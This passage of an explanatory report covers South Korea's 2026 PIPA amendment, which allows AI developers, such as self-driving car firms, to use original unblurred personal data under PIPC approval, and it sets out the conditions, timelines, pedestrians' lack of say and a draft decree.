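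The one accuracy figure that accompanied these decisions is hard to use. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces Measures to Enhance Competitiveness of Autonomous Vehicle Industry*, an article on a government plan of November 2025, reports that original footage can improve recognition accuracy "by up to 25%". It names no study, task or baseline, and "up to" means the typical gain is smaller. A 25% gain would contradict the published experiments on hidden faces if it were in finding pedestrians but not if it were in recognizing gaze, and nobody can check which was meant. 국토교통부's *자율주행 실증도시 추진방안* (2026), the land ministry's plan for testing 200 self-driving cars across the city of Gwangju, lists the duty to hide faces as an obstacle to AI training but gives no figure.

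Sandbox exemptions last two to four years, and the PIPC wanted a permanent legal basis. On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed one, which PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) explains by the practical difficulty of developing AI with only pseudonymized or anonymized data. The PIPC has to approve each case. According to the law firm BKL, in BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), an applicant must meet three conditions:

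- Developing the AI would be difficult with anonymized or pseudonymized data, given the kind of information involved.
- The applicant processes the data in a secure environment or takes other suitable safeguards.
- The purpose includes a public or social benefit or the protection of people's interests, and the risk of unjustified harm to anyone's interests is clearly low.

The PIPC's unofficial English translation joins the difficulty and the public interest with "or", but BKL's account of the articles requires all three conditions.

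BKL expects the law to cover testing a model's performance as well as training it, so a company could apply to run a no-worse-than test. The result could also serve as evidence for the difficulty condition if the company later applies to train on originals. BKL advises applicants to prepare an explanation of why anonymized data would not be enough. A measured rise in the miss rate would be more convincing than a general claim that blurred video is less useful.

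The PIPC must decide within 30 days, or 15 if it has already reviewed a similar case, according to *AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"...특례 신설 개보위법 개정안 국회 통과* (방, 2026). It then publishes the applicant's name and the main points of the review. It must stop the processing if the company breaks a condition or, without good reason, fails to start within six months. The law covers only data that the company has already collected lawfully. A company that wants to film more streets or pass its footage to someone else needs a separate legal ground.

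Pedestrians have no say in these approvals. Kwon Eun-gu, a patent attorney, objects in 권 (2026), in *[AI &amp; LAW] AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* that the patients, pedestrians and callers in recent trials never applied to take part. Kwon wants companies to prove their limits on access, sharing and storage as thoroughly as they prove the technology works. At its 2024 briefing, the PIPC planned for cars to signal their presence with lights or sounds and display contact details so that people could ask for deletion. The November 2025 plan kept a stricter rule for privately owned cars, whose footage companies must anonymize or pseudonymize before use, according to Financial News' *Full-scale Launch of 'Level 4' Self-Driving in 2027* (2025).

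The new law takes effect on 9 March 2027. On 23 November 2026 the PIPC published a draft decree that would require each company to appoint a person responsible for the data and to delete the data once it no longer needs them (박, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야*). A company that wants to retest later models on the same original footage would have to show that it still needs the footage.
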